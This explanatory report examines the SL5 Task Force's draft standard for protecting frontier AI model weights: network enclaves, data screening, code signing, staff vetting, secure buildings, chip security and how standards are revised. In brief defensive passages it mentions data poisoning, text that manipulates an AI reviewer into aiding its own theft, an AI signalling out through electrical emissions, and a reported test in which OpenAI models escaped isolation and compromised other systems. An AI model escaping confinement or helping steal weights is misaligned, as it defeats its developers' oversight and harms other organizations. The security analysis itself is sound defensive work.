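A transfer too large for an enclave's outbound limit, such as copying a finished model to another enclave, has to travel on encrypted physical media like hard drives. Nguyen (2026), in *Air-Gapped*, a paper from the security training organization SANS, identifies removable media as the main way attackers get around a network's isolation. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless to anyone without the key, but it would not stop a dishonest employee who had both the drive and the key. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" and leaves the details to the company.

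Drives are fast enough for an occasional copy but too slow for training one model at several sites. The chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, and each needs the others' results before it can go much further. Guo and Tomlinson describe training across several data centres as a way around the limits on power, cooling and space at any one site. Microsoft, for example, has linked data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables to train a model together in near real time.

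Training of this kind may not be feasible under the draft, because it depends on the fast links that the rules for enclaves forbid. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their key open questions. A company could build one very large site, or look for a training method that sends far less data between sites. If neither worked, it would have to train a smaller model or stop following this part of the standard.

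The restriction has a security reason. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept or secretly alter traffic on the links between data centres. The encryptors protect against this, but a link fast enough for training would also be fast enough for someone inside an enclave to send out the whole model.

### Screening incoming data

Data coming into the network is also a danger. It could include poisoned training examples, or code containing text that misleads the AI system reviewing it. An attacker who succeeded could sabotage research or even get a covered model to help steal itself.

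Under the draft, all outside data goes first to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors check it there for attempts to poison or manipulate models. Data that passes can enter the network, and data that fails goes into quarantine. The rule covers anything a model might read, including test questions, configuration files, images, audio and video.

Companies choose how sensitive the detectors should be, with stricter settings for riskier material such as training data. More sensitive detectors raise more false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged one file in 1,000 would quarantine 1,000 harmless files from a dataset of a million. The draft therefore lets companies have people review either everything in quarantine or just a sample large enough to check that the detectors work.

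The larger problem is poisoned files that the detectors miss. Thiergart and colleagues state that even the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that reliable detection is still an open research problem. Human reviewers would not catch a poisoned file that looked clean to the detectors, because reviewers see only files that the detectors flagged, could not process or found ambiguous.

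The draft has companies record which version of the detector checked each file, so that they can recheck old data when detectors improve. If a recheck reveals that a dataset was poisoned and the company has already trained a model on it, the company would have to repair or retrain the model.

So the screening rule requires something nobody yet knows how to do. Screening could still stop known attacks and make new ones harder, but a company should not assume that data is safe because it has passed.

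### Which code can run where

The draft varies the strictness of the approved-software control, CM-7(5), across the network, depending mainly on whether the code can reach the weights.

| Part of the network | What it is for | Code that can run there |
|---|---|---|
| Weight enclaves | Training, running and studying covered models | Only code that the company has tested and signed; no interactive coding |
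| Confined environments outside the enclaves | Experiments by researchers and AI models, with limited privileges | Code that has not been through full human review |
| The rest of the SL5 network | Systems that do not need direct access to covered weights | Approved software, with a list that balances security against speed of development |

Signing means attaching a cryptographic mark that shows who approved the code and that nobody has changed it since. In an enclave, the AI chips themselves must check the signature and run only signed code, including the small programs that carry out individual steps of a model's calculations.

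The ban on interactive coding would change how many researchers work. In an interactive environment, a researcher types a few lines, looks at the result and decides what to type next. Nobody can test those lines in advance, and anyone who took over the session could run any code beside the weights. The ban would remove that opportunity, but researchers would lose a quick way to explore a model.

Outside the enclaves, the draft deliberately allows more freedom. The main case is automated research, in which a covered model writes experiments and runs them in a confined environment, on separate or virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical machine). People could hardly review all the programs as fast as a model can write them.

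This freedom depends on the confinement working. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, during internal cybersecurity tests its models got past controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. On an SL5 network, an escaped model should have no route to the internet and would still have to break into an enclave to reach covered weights. But it could tamper with other experiments or with shared tools. The case suggests that a company should plan for some confined environments to fail.

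A company also has to decide promptly which models are covered. If an automated experiment outside the enclaves trains a small model that is unexpectedly capable, its weights have only the protection of the wider network until someone notices and moves the model into one.

### Two people for operations on the weights

The SL5 draft standard includes dual authorization as a control for commands that involve covered models or the encryption keys that protect them. For any operation on the weights, at least one approver must be a custodian, someone at SenL-5, the highest of the Task Force's five sensitivity levels for staff. The company has to enforce the rule technically, for example with a split key. The draft treats this as especially important because a private company cannot vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can.

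Thiergart and colleagues let each company choose which commands require two people. A company that requires two people only to copy or export weights would seldom use the procedure. One that also requires them to start a fine-tuning run might use it dozens of times a day, and would need custodians available at night and at weekends to keep its chips in use.

The second company would get some extra protection, because a malicious fine-tuning run could plant hidden behaviour in a model. But in an automated laboratory, models could propose new runs much faster than two people could review them.

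### One experiment from idea to result

The draft contains no worked example of a research project. The following hypothetical case applies its rules to one.

Example – A researcher tries to make a model admit ignorance

A researcher has an idea for a fine-tuning method that would teach a covered model to say when it does not know an answer. The experiment needs a public set of quiz questions.

1. The researcher requests the questions, which arrive in the staging area. The researcher waits for the automated screening and, if it flags any files, perhaps for a human reviewer.
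2. The researcher writes the code and tries it on a small, less risky model in a confined environment. The code needs many corrections, but there is no wait for approval because it can run without full review.
3. The method works on the small model, so the researcher submits the code for use in the enclave. The researcher waits for testing and signing.
4. The job is ready to start. If the company's dual authorization list includes fine-tuning, the researcher waits for two people to approve the run, one of them a custodian.
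5. The run crashes because of a fault that appears only with the larger model. The researcher corrects one line and waits for testing and signing again.
6. The next run succeeds. The scores are tiny and leave the enclave at once. The model's full answers take up more space, and the researcher may have to wait if other teams are using the outbound allowance.
7. The scores show that the model now claims ignorance about chemistry questions that it used to answer correctly. To find out why, the researcher wants to examine its internal calculations. Interactive coding is not possible, so the researcher writes an analysis program and waits for testing and signing a third time.
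8. A team at another site wants the improved model. The weights are too large for the outbound limit, so the team waits while authorized staff copy them to an encrypted drive and transport it.

The length of these waits would depend mostly on steps 3, 5 and 7. If testing and signing took two hours, a program that needed four corrections would spend ten hours being tested and signed before it ran properly. If automated tools did most of the work and cut each round to five minutes, the total would be 25 minutes. The draft requires testing thorough enough to guard against a state attacker but sets no time limit.

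The burden would also vary among researchers. Someone who works mainly on small models might rarely go beyond step 2, but an interpretability researcher, who looks inside large models and follows up on unexpected results, would return to step 7 with almost every new question. This could slow some of the research that companies rely on to understand whether their models are safe.

Companies could reduce the waiting without changing the rules. They could test and sign a general analysis tool once, then let researchers choose from a fixed set of measurements. They could also keep a realistic practice model outside the enclave, so that most faults appear before step 3. But a fixed tool only helps with questions its designers expected, and a practice model won't reproduce every fault of the real one.

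### From a written design to a working one

In theory, the main parts of the design support each other. Unreviewed code runs where it has no direct access to covered weights, and the outbound limit still applies if monitoring fails. The conflict between keeping enclaves separate and training at several sites remains unresolved.

To learn whether the hardware cap has a flaw, whether researchers can still do good work and whether a company could afford the whole system, someone has to build it, attack it and watch people use it.

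The Task Force has started on this. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page for applicants to a research training programme, describes plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier AI companies. Applicants can work on isolating its networks, on frameworks for testing it with simulated attacks, or on the next version of the standard. The projects also include "benchmarking researcher productivity", which would measure waits like those in the example.

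## The SL5 draft standard: staff, buildings and chips

Network limits can slow a thief, but people still have to hold the keys, repair the machines and work near the weights, so the SL5 draft also sets rules for staff, buildings and AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues replace government clearances with a private system, adapt the rules for SCIFs, and require chip security features that manufacturers only partly provide.

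### Five sensitivity levels

Under the draft, a company gives every job a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much access the job gives to covered models and critical security systems. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of model weights. A separate framework document defines the levels in detail. The company reviews each job's level every year and whenever the duties change significantly.

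All staff, even at SenL-1, complete a "Private SF-86". The SF-86 is the government's long questionnaire for clearance applicants, covering past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and criminal record. A company would ask similar questions but could check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations added at this level |
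|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86 | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Nondisclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Increases with level | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Private SF-86, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Increases with level | Acknowledging dual authorization; giving notice of travel |
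| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of activity on compartmented systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions on later employment |

The company rescreens SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a higher level or whose monitoring raises a concern. Government vetting can leave much longer gaps. *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the UK's standard Security Clearance needs a formal review only after ten years, and that the highest level of clearance can run for seven. RUSI considers this a weakness because each check captures a person's situation at a single moment.

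Frequent rescreening shortens the gap between checks but doesn't eliminate it. If a foreign intelligence service recruited a custodian two months after a check, the custodian could work for another 11 months before the next one. Monitoring has to cover that period. If it reveals a warning sign, the company can suspend the custodian's access while its security, legal and human resources staff investigate.

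Some of the private rules are looser than the government's. A SenL-4 employee only has to give notice of travel, while ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* requires cleared staff to submit an itinerary and get approval before most personal trips abroad.

Limits on later employment would also be weaker, because they would depend on a contract. The Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees* describes legal limits on former intelligence staff working for foreign governments or companies those governments control. An AI company would have to sue a former custodian who broke the contract. California, where several frontier laboratories have their headquarters, also refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

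### The case against relying on clearances

In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that several government practices would not work for AI laboratories. The laboratories employ many non-citizens in technical jobs, perhaps including critical ones they could not refill. Clearances take too long, extreme compartmentalization would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and engineers would refuse to move to remote sites. Thiergart proposed adapting government methods where possible and creating new ones where necessary, including new checks open to anyone who wants to work on the US side.

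Thiergart gave no measurements of these costs, and the arguments are not equally strong. Citizenship is the hardest obstacle, because faster processing would not make non-citizens eligible. The SenL system could admit them, but a company would still have to vet them. Vetting a researcher who grew up and studied abroad would mean checking foreign schools, employers and court records. The Task Force has not yet decided what would count as equivalent screening for non-citizens or for staff in international offices.

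The draft's approach to compartmentalization is a compromise. It mentions compartmented systems mainly in connection with SenL-5, so most researchers could presumably still discuss their work with colleagues. The burden would fall mainly on the people who work most closely with the weights.

The argument about speed is the easiest to check. *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, gives DCSA's figures for contractors' staff. Excluding the slowest 10% of cases, a Top Secret clearance took 227 days and a Secret clearance 156 in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026 (October to December 2025). ClearanceJobs reported that the times had risen to 243 and 197 days by the third quarter.

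These times would be too long for the SL5 Task Force's goal of activation within three to six months. A company that applied for Top Secret clearances on the day of its decision would wait about eight months. It could apply earlier, but it would still face the same delay with each new hire who lacked a clearance. Even CISA, the government's own cybersecurity agency, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

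The investigation stage has become faster. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, reported in its progress report *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) that DCSA's investigations took an average of 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret, its fastest times in over a decade. But investigation is only the middle stage. In ClearanceJobs' third-quarter figures, adjudication, when officials decide whether to grant the clearance, took 126 of the 243 days for a Top Secret clearance.

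DCSA hopes to speed up the process with AI. One of its officials said AI could cut parts of the work from "months to hours", Defense One (2026) reported. If AI sped up the whole process that much, Thiergart's argument about speed would be much weaker, but the citizenship problem would remain.

These figures are approximate. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found errors and gaps in the official statistics, including unmeasured time at the start of the process. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide from a job board for cleared workers, GAO found 86% of agencies' timeliness data inaccurate, and a third of it was off by more than 20%.

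Published times also differ because they cover different groups of people and different stages. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, counts five ways of measuring the wait and cites a government-wide average of 205 days for Top Secret. But even if the true figure for contractors were 20% below 243 days, it would still be 194 days, more than six months.

The government sometimes grants interim clearances that let people work during the wait, and the SL5 draft allows provisional access during private vetting if the company adds other safeguards. The draft sets no time limit for SenL vetting, so a company's own process could also be slow, especially if it had to interview people in several countries.

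### What private vetting can miss

A faster process is useful only if it catches the people it should. The draft assumes an attacker with years to prepare, who could send a well-qualified engineer with a clean record and genuine referees. A government investigator might find a link to a foreign intelligence service in classified files. A company has no right to search those files, and its interviews might reveal nothing. Lying on a company's form is also less risky than lying on the government's, because the main penalty is dismissal rather than prosecution.

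Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is "inherently limited" and offer SenL as the strongest form that companies could feasibly run themselves. Dual authorization serves as a backstop, but two custodians could still collude, or a spy could persuade a colleague that a harmful command was routine.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a June 2026 web edition of the screening rule, sets out two paths for the highest levels. In the first, a formal partnership, the government investigates staff and decides whom to approve. The Task Force expects this path to give the strongest assurance, but it may need new legal authority. Companies could use the second path, SenL, on their own, though it would work much better if the government shared information.

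The partnership could bring back the delays that SenL was meant to avoid. Information sharing might be a useful compromise. A company could run its own interviews and ask the government only whether its files contained a serious concern. However, an agency might not want to answer if the reply could expose a secret source, and a company might reject an innocent applicant without knowing what the concern was.

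The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets rules under which many of the companies it licenses must run their own programmes for authorizing unescorted access and guarding against insider threats. IFP cites this precedent in proposing that CISA and DCSA develop a screening process for AI staff, with exceptions to employment law if necessary.

This approach would set a common minimum standard for private vetting and give it firmer legal backing. But AI laboratories have no federal regulator like the NRC, so someone would first have to decide who sets the rules and who checks compliance.

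Existing privacy laws could also restrict monitoring. The draft names three as a concern:

- The California Privacy Rights Act gives people, including employees, rights over the personal data that larger companies hold about them.
- California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background checks and requires employers to notify the people they check.
- Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which it might want to use at secure doors.

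A custodian in San Francisco, for example, might ask to see what the company's monitoring had recorded. If the company had to reveal it, a spy could learn which behaviour attracts attention. In June 2026, the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still listed these laws as unresolved, along with whether private vetting is sufficient.

### Buildings based on SCIFs

The draft calls a protected area a Red Zone. All hardware on the SL5 network, and every desk from which someone can use the network, must be inside one. A Black Zone has no network path to protected information. The same building can contain both kinds of zone.

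Most of the construction rules, including those on soundproofing and shielding against stray signals, come from ICD 705. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, generally without windows. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. Every entrance has two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an authorized person.

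Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are not allowed in a Red Zone. Two researchers at different sites could share files over the SL5 network, but could not discuss them on a video call from their desks. They could hold the call from a Black Zone, but only without their files and without saying anything secret.

Thiergart and colleagues change the government rules in four main ways:

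- **Information:** the rules protect covered models and the company's secrets instead of classified information.
- **People:** SenL-5 status replaces a government clearance.
- **Approval:** the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building, instead of an official from an intelligence agency.
- **Cables:** all traffic from a weight enclave that leaves a Red Zone must travel through hardened or alarmed cable routes, even if it is encrypted. SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

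A company does not have to adopt all of ICD 705. The required parts depend on whether it mainly fears the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, models that act against their developer, and the theft of algorithmic insights. The draft does not list the parts that each threat requires. Soundproofing, for example, does little to prevent the theft of weights, because terabytes of data are too much to read aloud, but it matters much more for protecting a training method that a researcher can explain in a sentence.

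The draft also requires shielded racks for systems that process covered models. Copying a whole model through stray radio signals would probably take far too long, but a thief could pick up an encryption key, which is tiny, and use it to unlock a stolen drive. Another reason for the shielding is that an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying the electrical signals it produces. The specification is 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. The Task Force has not decided whether a weaker specification would be enough.

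The choice is hard to reverse. A company that plans only for the theft of weights might save money on soundproofing, then have to rebuild its offices when it decides that its insights are just as valuable. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, still a prototype, would let users add sets of controls for particular assumptions, such as distrust of the construction firm, though a company would need to choose that set before construction began.

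Self-certification raises a problem like that of private vetting. A chief security officer who finds a flaw in a finished building may have to tell the chief executive that hundreds of researchers cannot move in. An outside official would face less pressure to approve the building. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of private accreditation as an open question. IFP proposes that government teams attack important AI systems every quarter, including by breaking in physically. This would provide an independent test even if companies continued to approve their own buildings.

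### Who can enter alone

Under the draft, nobody can enter a Red Zone alone, and two authorized people must be present at all times. SenL-5 staff need no escort, but one of them must continuously escort anyone else who enters, including SenL-4 colleagues and visiting technicians. The company must log what the escorted person does.

This rule could be very expensive in an office. A researcher who uses the SL5 network but never handles weights still works in a Red Zone, and so needs either the highest sensitivity level or an escort.

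Example – An office for 60 researchers

A laboratory opens a city office where 60 researchers use the SL5 network. Twelve are at SenL-5 and the other 48 need escorts, so each SenL-5 researcher has to watch four colleagues all day and gets little other work done. One evening, a SenL-5 researcher wants to come back to fix a failed experiment, but first has to find a second authorized person.

The laboratory could raise all 60 people to SenL-5. It would no longer need escorts, but it would have to rescreen about 55 people a year at the highest level, and all 60 would face restrictions on later employment. Five times as many people would also be able to enter without an escort.

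The June edition of the screening rule refers to unescorted access to weight enclaves, which cover a much smaller area than the Red Zones as a whole. If the Task Force narrowed the entry rule in the same way, the researchers in the example could work at lower levels, and only the enclaves would need custodians. A company might then be able to wait for government clearances for the few custodians who were US citizens and use SenL for everyone else.

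### Chips that keep the host computer out

Locked rooms and vetted staff do not protect the weights from an attacker who has taken over a server. An AI chip normally depends on a host, the computer that starts it, loads its data and manages its memory. Under the draft, the AI chips in weight enclaves must protect the weights even from a compromised host. The process works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it checks its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and rejects any that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature.
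2. The chip proves its identity with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the hardware and that the host cannot read. It also provides a signed record of its firmware, so that another computer can check the chip before sending it anything sensitive.
3. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip closes part of its memory to the host and only then decrypts them. Even an administrator with full control of the host cannot reopen that memory.
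4. If the work needs several chips, they check each other's identity and exchange data over encrypted links.
5. The chip encrypts its results before it lets the host read them.

The weights must be unencrypted while the chip is calculating. The draft therefore also requires tamper protection, which detects attempts to open or probe the chip and might respond by erasing the data. Together, these features would limit what a dishonest technician could do. For instance, someone who tapped a cable between two chips would get only encrypted data. Some of the protection may slow the chips down, depending on the workload.

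Chips on the market in March 2026 did not meet all of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which relied on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate their memory and check code. The draft requires the AI chip to control these functions itself. Commercial chips were also generally not designed to protect against physical attacks, which a dishonest employee or repair technician might be able to carry out.

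A company can write the missing features into its purchase contracts, but it has to do so before tapeout, when the manufacturer sends the finished design to the factory. After that, nobody can add a hardware key store or a new memory barrier to those chips, and the company would have to wait for the next design, which could take years. A developer that designs its own chips has more control over their features than one that buys them, and a small customer may have little influence over a large manufacturer.

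Software can fill one of the gaps. The draft suggests combining several steps of a model's calculations into larger programs that the company has checked for ways to leak data. The company could do this without the chip maker's help, but engineers would have to write and check more complicated code whenever researchers changed their methods.

The chip maker remains a weak point. An attacker who stole its signing key might be able to install firmware that switched off the other protections, and an attacker who altered the chip at the factory could add a hidden way around them. The draft requires companies to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, look for counterfeit parts, and inspect critical hardware with methods such as X-rays. They must also assess their suppliers and pass security requirements down to the suppliers' subcontractors. Testing a sample can show that the security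 features work, but it might miss a carefully hidden change.

The draft also calls for using several suppliers where feasible, so that one compromised firm does not affect everything. This is easier for network equipment than for advanced AI chips, which only a few firms can make. Thiergart argued in 2025 that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so companies would need other safeguards.

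The government could help with some of this. It has a programme for trusted chip production, but private companies can use it only for government contracts. It also has anti-tamper technology that it has been reluctant to share, and IFP recommends funding the transfer of such technology to commercial chip makers.

The Task Force does not know whether suitable chips will be available in time for its 2028 or 2029 target. A company that had to activate SL5 without them would depend more on its custodians and locked rooms, and therefore on the private vetting and self-certification that the Task Force is still unsure about.

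## How security rules have been revised, and what happened when they were not

Companies would need years to produce the buildings and chips described in the SL5 draft, while attackers can change their methods within months. A standard that covers both needs a way to revise some rules quickly and leave others alone. Older US security regimes have tried several ways to do this. In some, the rules fell badly behind, and in others the staff or testing tools did.

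### RAND's comparison of US regimes

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) compared US regimes for protecting sensitive data or dangerous sites. They chose regimes that apply mainly to nongovernment organizations and differ in design. Government agencies run most of them, but industry groups run or help run others, and participation is compulsory in some and voluntary in the rest. The number of regimes is given as seven in the text, but the overview lists eight: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, unclassified defence information, federal cloud services, health records and payment cards.

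Mitch and colleagues found four elements in every regime:

- a body with the authority, staff and expertise to run it
- security requirements
- a way to check compliance
- a way to enforce it, such as fines, loss of a licence or public disclosure.

Where one of these elements was weak, fewer organizations complied and security gaps were more frequent. Revision probably depends most on the first, because a body that can barely keep up with its inspections is unlikely to have staff free to rewrite its rules.

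Mitch and colleagues could not draw firm conclusions about which regime produces the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the covered organizations are. They also warn that some features of each regime may be political compromises. Their comparison therefore doesn't show which regime an AI company should copy, and their cases are more useful as a record of how regimes go wrong.

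### Old guidance, long queues and weak tests

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards are the clearest case of neglected rules. They set 18 outcomes for high-risk plants, such as deterring theft and securing computer systems, and let each plant choose how to achieve them. The Department of Homeland Security published guidance on the outcomes in 2009. GAO found in 2020 that the department had not reviewed or updated the cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years, and that some plants no longer considered it relevant.

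The required outcomes were still relevant, since a plant still has to secure its computers, but the advice on how to achieve them was out of date. In 2023 the programme's legal authority expired, so its administrators could no longer enforce any of its rules.

FedRAMP had a different problem. It could not process the growing number of applications from cloud providers fast enough. According to Mitch and colleagues, some agencies responded to the delays by using services that had no authorization. The requirements did not protect the information on those services. Similarly, if researchers in an AI laboratory had to wait days for someone to test and sign their code, they might move the work to a less protected system or keep using an old approved program with a known flaw.

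In the payment card industry, testing was the weak point. Merchants can show part of their compliance through automated scans that look for known flaws from outside their networks. When researchers tested the scanners, some did not consistently detect known flaws, and merchants with serious unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates. Even frequent revisions to the rules could leave this problem in place if nobody updated or tested the scanners.

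Under the health rules, organizations at first assessed themselves. When the government began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The number of investigators still fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, reaching 60 at one point, while complaints and incidents rose. In 2019, audits found that some defense contractors lacked multifactor login despite claiming to meet the Defense Department's rules. The department responded with CMMC, a revision that mainly changed who checks compliance, by requiring independent assessments for many contractors.

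An AI regulator would have one advantage over these bodies, which is that only a few companies build frontier models, so its inspectors could get to know each of them. The health rules cover more than a million organizations. But the AI inspectors would need rarer skills, and the regulator would have to compete with the laboratories to hire people who have them.

The electricity grid's rules took longest to change. A blackout in 1965 cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States and led to voluntary reliability standards, which some companies did not fully follow. Congress made standards enforceable only in 2005, after a larger blackout in 2003.

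AI developers may not get such an obvious warning. Everyone notices a blackout, but a company whose weights have been copied still has its own copy and may see nothing wrong. If a standard's owners wait for a public disaster before revising it, a foreign intelligence service could keep stealing weights by the same method for years.

### How different kinds of rules age

Mitch and colleagues sort requirements into three main kinds, which many regimes combine. Prescriptive rules specify how to do something, outcome-based rules specify what to achieve, and risk-informed rules vary with the danger each organization faces. Each kind goes out of date in a different way.

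| Kind of rule | Example | What goes out of date first | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Change passwords every 90 days | The method | Companies keep doing something that no longer helps |
| Outcome-based | Secure the site's computers | Guidance, and assessors' idea of what is good enough | Companies meet the wording with weak measures |
| Risk-informed | Use stronger controls above a risk threshold | The threshold or the risk assessment | Dangerous systems get light protection |

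In 2017 NIST advised against requiring routine password changes, because people tend to respond by choosing weaker passwords. Version 3.2.1 of the payment card standard, which remained valid until March 2024, still required a change every 90 days, so auditors had to enforce the rule on merchants for almost seven years after NIST advised against it.

One advantage of prescriptive rules is that people can see when they are out of date. Anyone could compare the two documents and point out the conflict. Prescriptive rules are also easier to follow. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the rules for classified contracts were easier to comply with because they were unambiguous, though other interviewees found prescriptive rules too rigid. The payment card standard lets companies use an alternative measure if they can show that it achieves the same objective.

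Outcome-based rules need fewer amendments. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a perimeter fence would make little sense on an open campus, but a rule requiring the university to keep intruders out would let it put better locks on that building. The same wording could cover a new kind of lock in ten years.

The drawback is that someone has to judge whether each plan is good enough. In practice, assessors then update the standard through their decisions, and two assessors may update it differently. Without new guidance, as in the chemical programme, they may keep approving measures that stopped working years ago.

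Risk-informed rules can adapt without amendment if the organization reassesses its risks often, but they fail when the measure of risk no longer reflects the danger. One of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues sketch for AI would cover developers according to how much computing power they use for training. But at the rate of algorithmic improvement that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported for 2012 to 2023, in two years a developer could match a model that only just meets the threshold today with an eighth of the computing power, and the rule would not cover that developer.

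The SL5 draft avoids this problem because a company designates a model as covered once the model passes a capability threshold, however little it cost to train. But the company also sets the threshold, and could set it too high.

### Numbered releases

The simplest way to update a standard is to publish a new edition with a new number. NIST published revision 4 of SP 800-53 in 2013 and revision 5 in 2020. It now also makes smaller releases between revisions. In June 2025 an executive order required NIST to improve SP 800-53's guidance on software updates, and on 27 August NIST published release 5.2.0, which added a few items, including one on finding the root cause when an update fails. The process took less than three months, partly because the change was so narrow.

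Users can tell from a version number exactly which text they are working from, but they may still not move to the new one. Thiergart and colleagues list the August 2025 revision among their references but cite the December 2020 edition for the controls. They also cite the 2014 edition of CNSSI 1253, although CNSS issued a new one in 2022. Citing the older controls probably matters little, because the 2025 additions mostly concern software updates, which the draft barely covers. Citing the older CNSSI 1253 could matter more when the Task Force maps IL6 to SL5, because IL6 includes CNSSI 1253 and the mapping will have to follow one of the two editions.

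Australia's government revises its Information Security Manual more often, usually every few months. *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, an article by the trade publication IDM, reports that the June 2026 release redefined software developers to include AI, so existing rules, including those on threat modelling, security testing and scanning for exposed passwords, also apply to code written by AI tools. A new control, ISM-2121, bars developers from tasks for which they lack the security skills, and IDM suggests that organizations must now ask whether an AI tool has those skills.

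Changing one definition was quick, but complying with the change could take longer. A team that used an AI coding tool might have to check the tool's work against a dozen rules that had previously applied only to people. A laboratory whose models write most of its code could immediately face a very large new task.

### Delayed requirements

A standards body can also publish a rule now and enforce it later. The payment card industry did this with version 4 of its standard, PCI DSS, published in March 2022. Companies could keep using the old version until March 2024. Most of the new requirements, including multifactor login for all access to systems that hold card data, remained optional until 31 March 2025.

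Merchants had three years to budget, buy equipment and train staff. Criminals could also learn from the delay which defences many merchants might not yet have. A long delay is therefore a poor response to an attack already under way.

Chip makers cannot add security features to a finished design, so a rule requiring them immediately would leave companies with no chips they could legally buy. If the SL5 standard instead set a date several years ahead, chip makers could design for it, and companies could rely on locked rooms and vetted staff in the meantime. The current draft gives a general target of 2028 or 2029 but no separate date for each control.

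### Continuous checking

FedRAMP has tried to shorten its queues by changing how providers prove that they comply. In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs the programme, announced FedRAMP 20x, which began with services at the lowest impact level. Providers show that they meet a set of "key security indicators", as far as possible through automated checks that run repeatedly. The older process relies much more on long written descriptions and a yearly assessment.

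If an engineer accidentally switches off a protection the day after a yearly assessment, the mistake might go unnoticed for 12 months. An hourly check would catch it the same day. The programme can also add or tighten a check without waiting for every provider to rewrite its documents.

Automated checks would work well for an AI laboratory's technical settings. A program could test every hour whether each chip in a weight enclave still rejects unsigned code, without interrupting researchers' work. It could not detect whether someone was blackmailing a custodian. The payment card scanners are also a warning, because a faulty automated check produces a wrong result many times a day instead of once a year.

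The SL5 draft allows no external connections to the isolated network, so an outside assessor could not watch the results live. Staff would have to carry the results out, or the company would have to have the assessor work on site.

### Fixed and moving references

Laws and contracts often adopt a standard by citing it. Citing a specific edition keeps the requirements stable, but they become outdated. Citing whichever edition is current keeps them up to date, but lets the standard's authors change legal duties without asking the government body that wrote the law.

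The Defense Department's standard contract clause required contractors to follow whichever version of NIST's SP 800-171 was in effect when the department invited bids. Contractors had built their systems around revision 2, and the department was designing CMMC assessments to match. On 2 May 2024, 12 days before NIST published revision 3, the department told contractors to keep using revision 2.

Without that decision, companies bidding in late May would have had to meet requirements that nobody was ready to assess. The fix was meant to be temporary, but the department wrote revision 2 into its CMMC regulation in October 2024, and CMMC Level 2 still uses it two and a half years after NIST replaced it. Federal rules make this kind of lag hard to avoid, because a regulation that incorporates another document covers only the edition approved at the time. To adopt a new edition, an agency generally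 has to change the regulation, which can require a cost assessment and public comment.

Revision 3 also has parameters for organizations to fill in. In April 2025 the department published the values it wanted for these parameters, which lets contractors prepare before the switch. This is a sensible compromise, though contractors have to maintain one set of controls while planning for another.

### How the SL5 draft can change

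The SL5 Task Force describes its draft as a first version that will need significant refinement. Several features should make it easier to revise.

Because of the overlay format, the Task Force may not need to write anything new when NIST improves an ordinary control. It can also revise its separate document on staff vetting without reopening the rules on networks or chips.

The draft also leaves many blanks for the company to fill in. It fixes some parameters, such as the 13 months between checks for SenL-5 staff, but not others, such as how often to review the list of approved software or test whether data can be smuggled out. The most important blank is probably the limit on outbound bandwidth.

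Example – A new way to shrink a model

A company has a covered model of 2,000 gigabytes and lets 10 gigabytes a day leave the enclave. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 200 days to copy the model, and the company considers this long enough. Then a researcher discovers a way to compress models to a tenth of their size with little loss of ability, which would cut the thief's time to 20 days.

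To get back to 200 days, the company has to cut the limit to 1 gigabyte a day. Because the standard leaves the threshold blank, the company can do so immediately. If the standard had fixed the limit at 10 gigabytes, the company could still be stricter, but a competitor could stay at 10 and remain compliant until the Task Force published a revision. The lower limit would be hard on researchers whose ordinary results already take up 5 gigabytes a day, because most of their work would have to move inside the enclave or wait.

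The blank allows a quick response but does not require one. A company under commercial pressure might decide that 20 days is acceptable after all. A better rule might fix the minimum time a theft must take and let companies calculate the bandwidth limit from that time and the size of the model.

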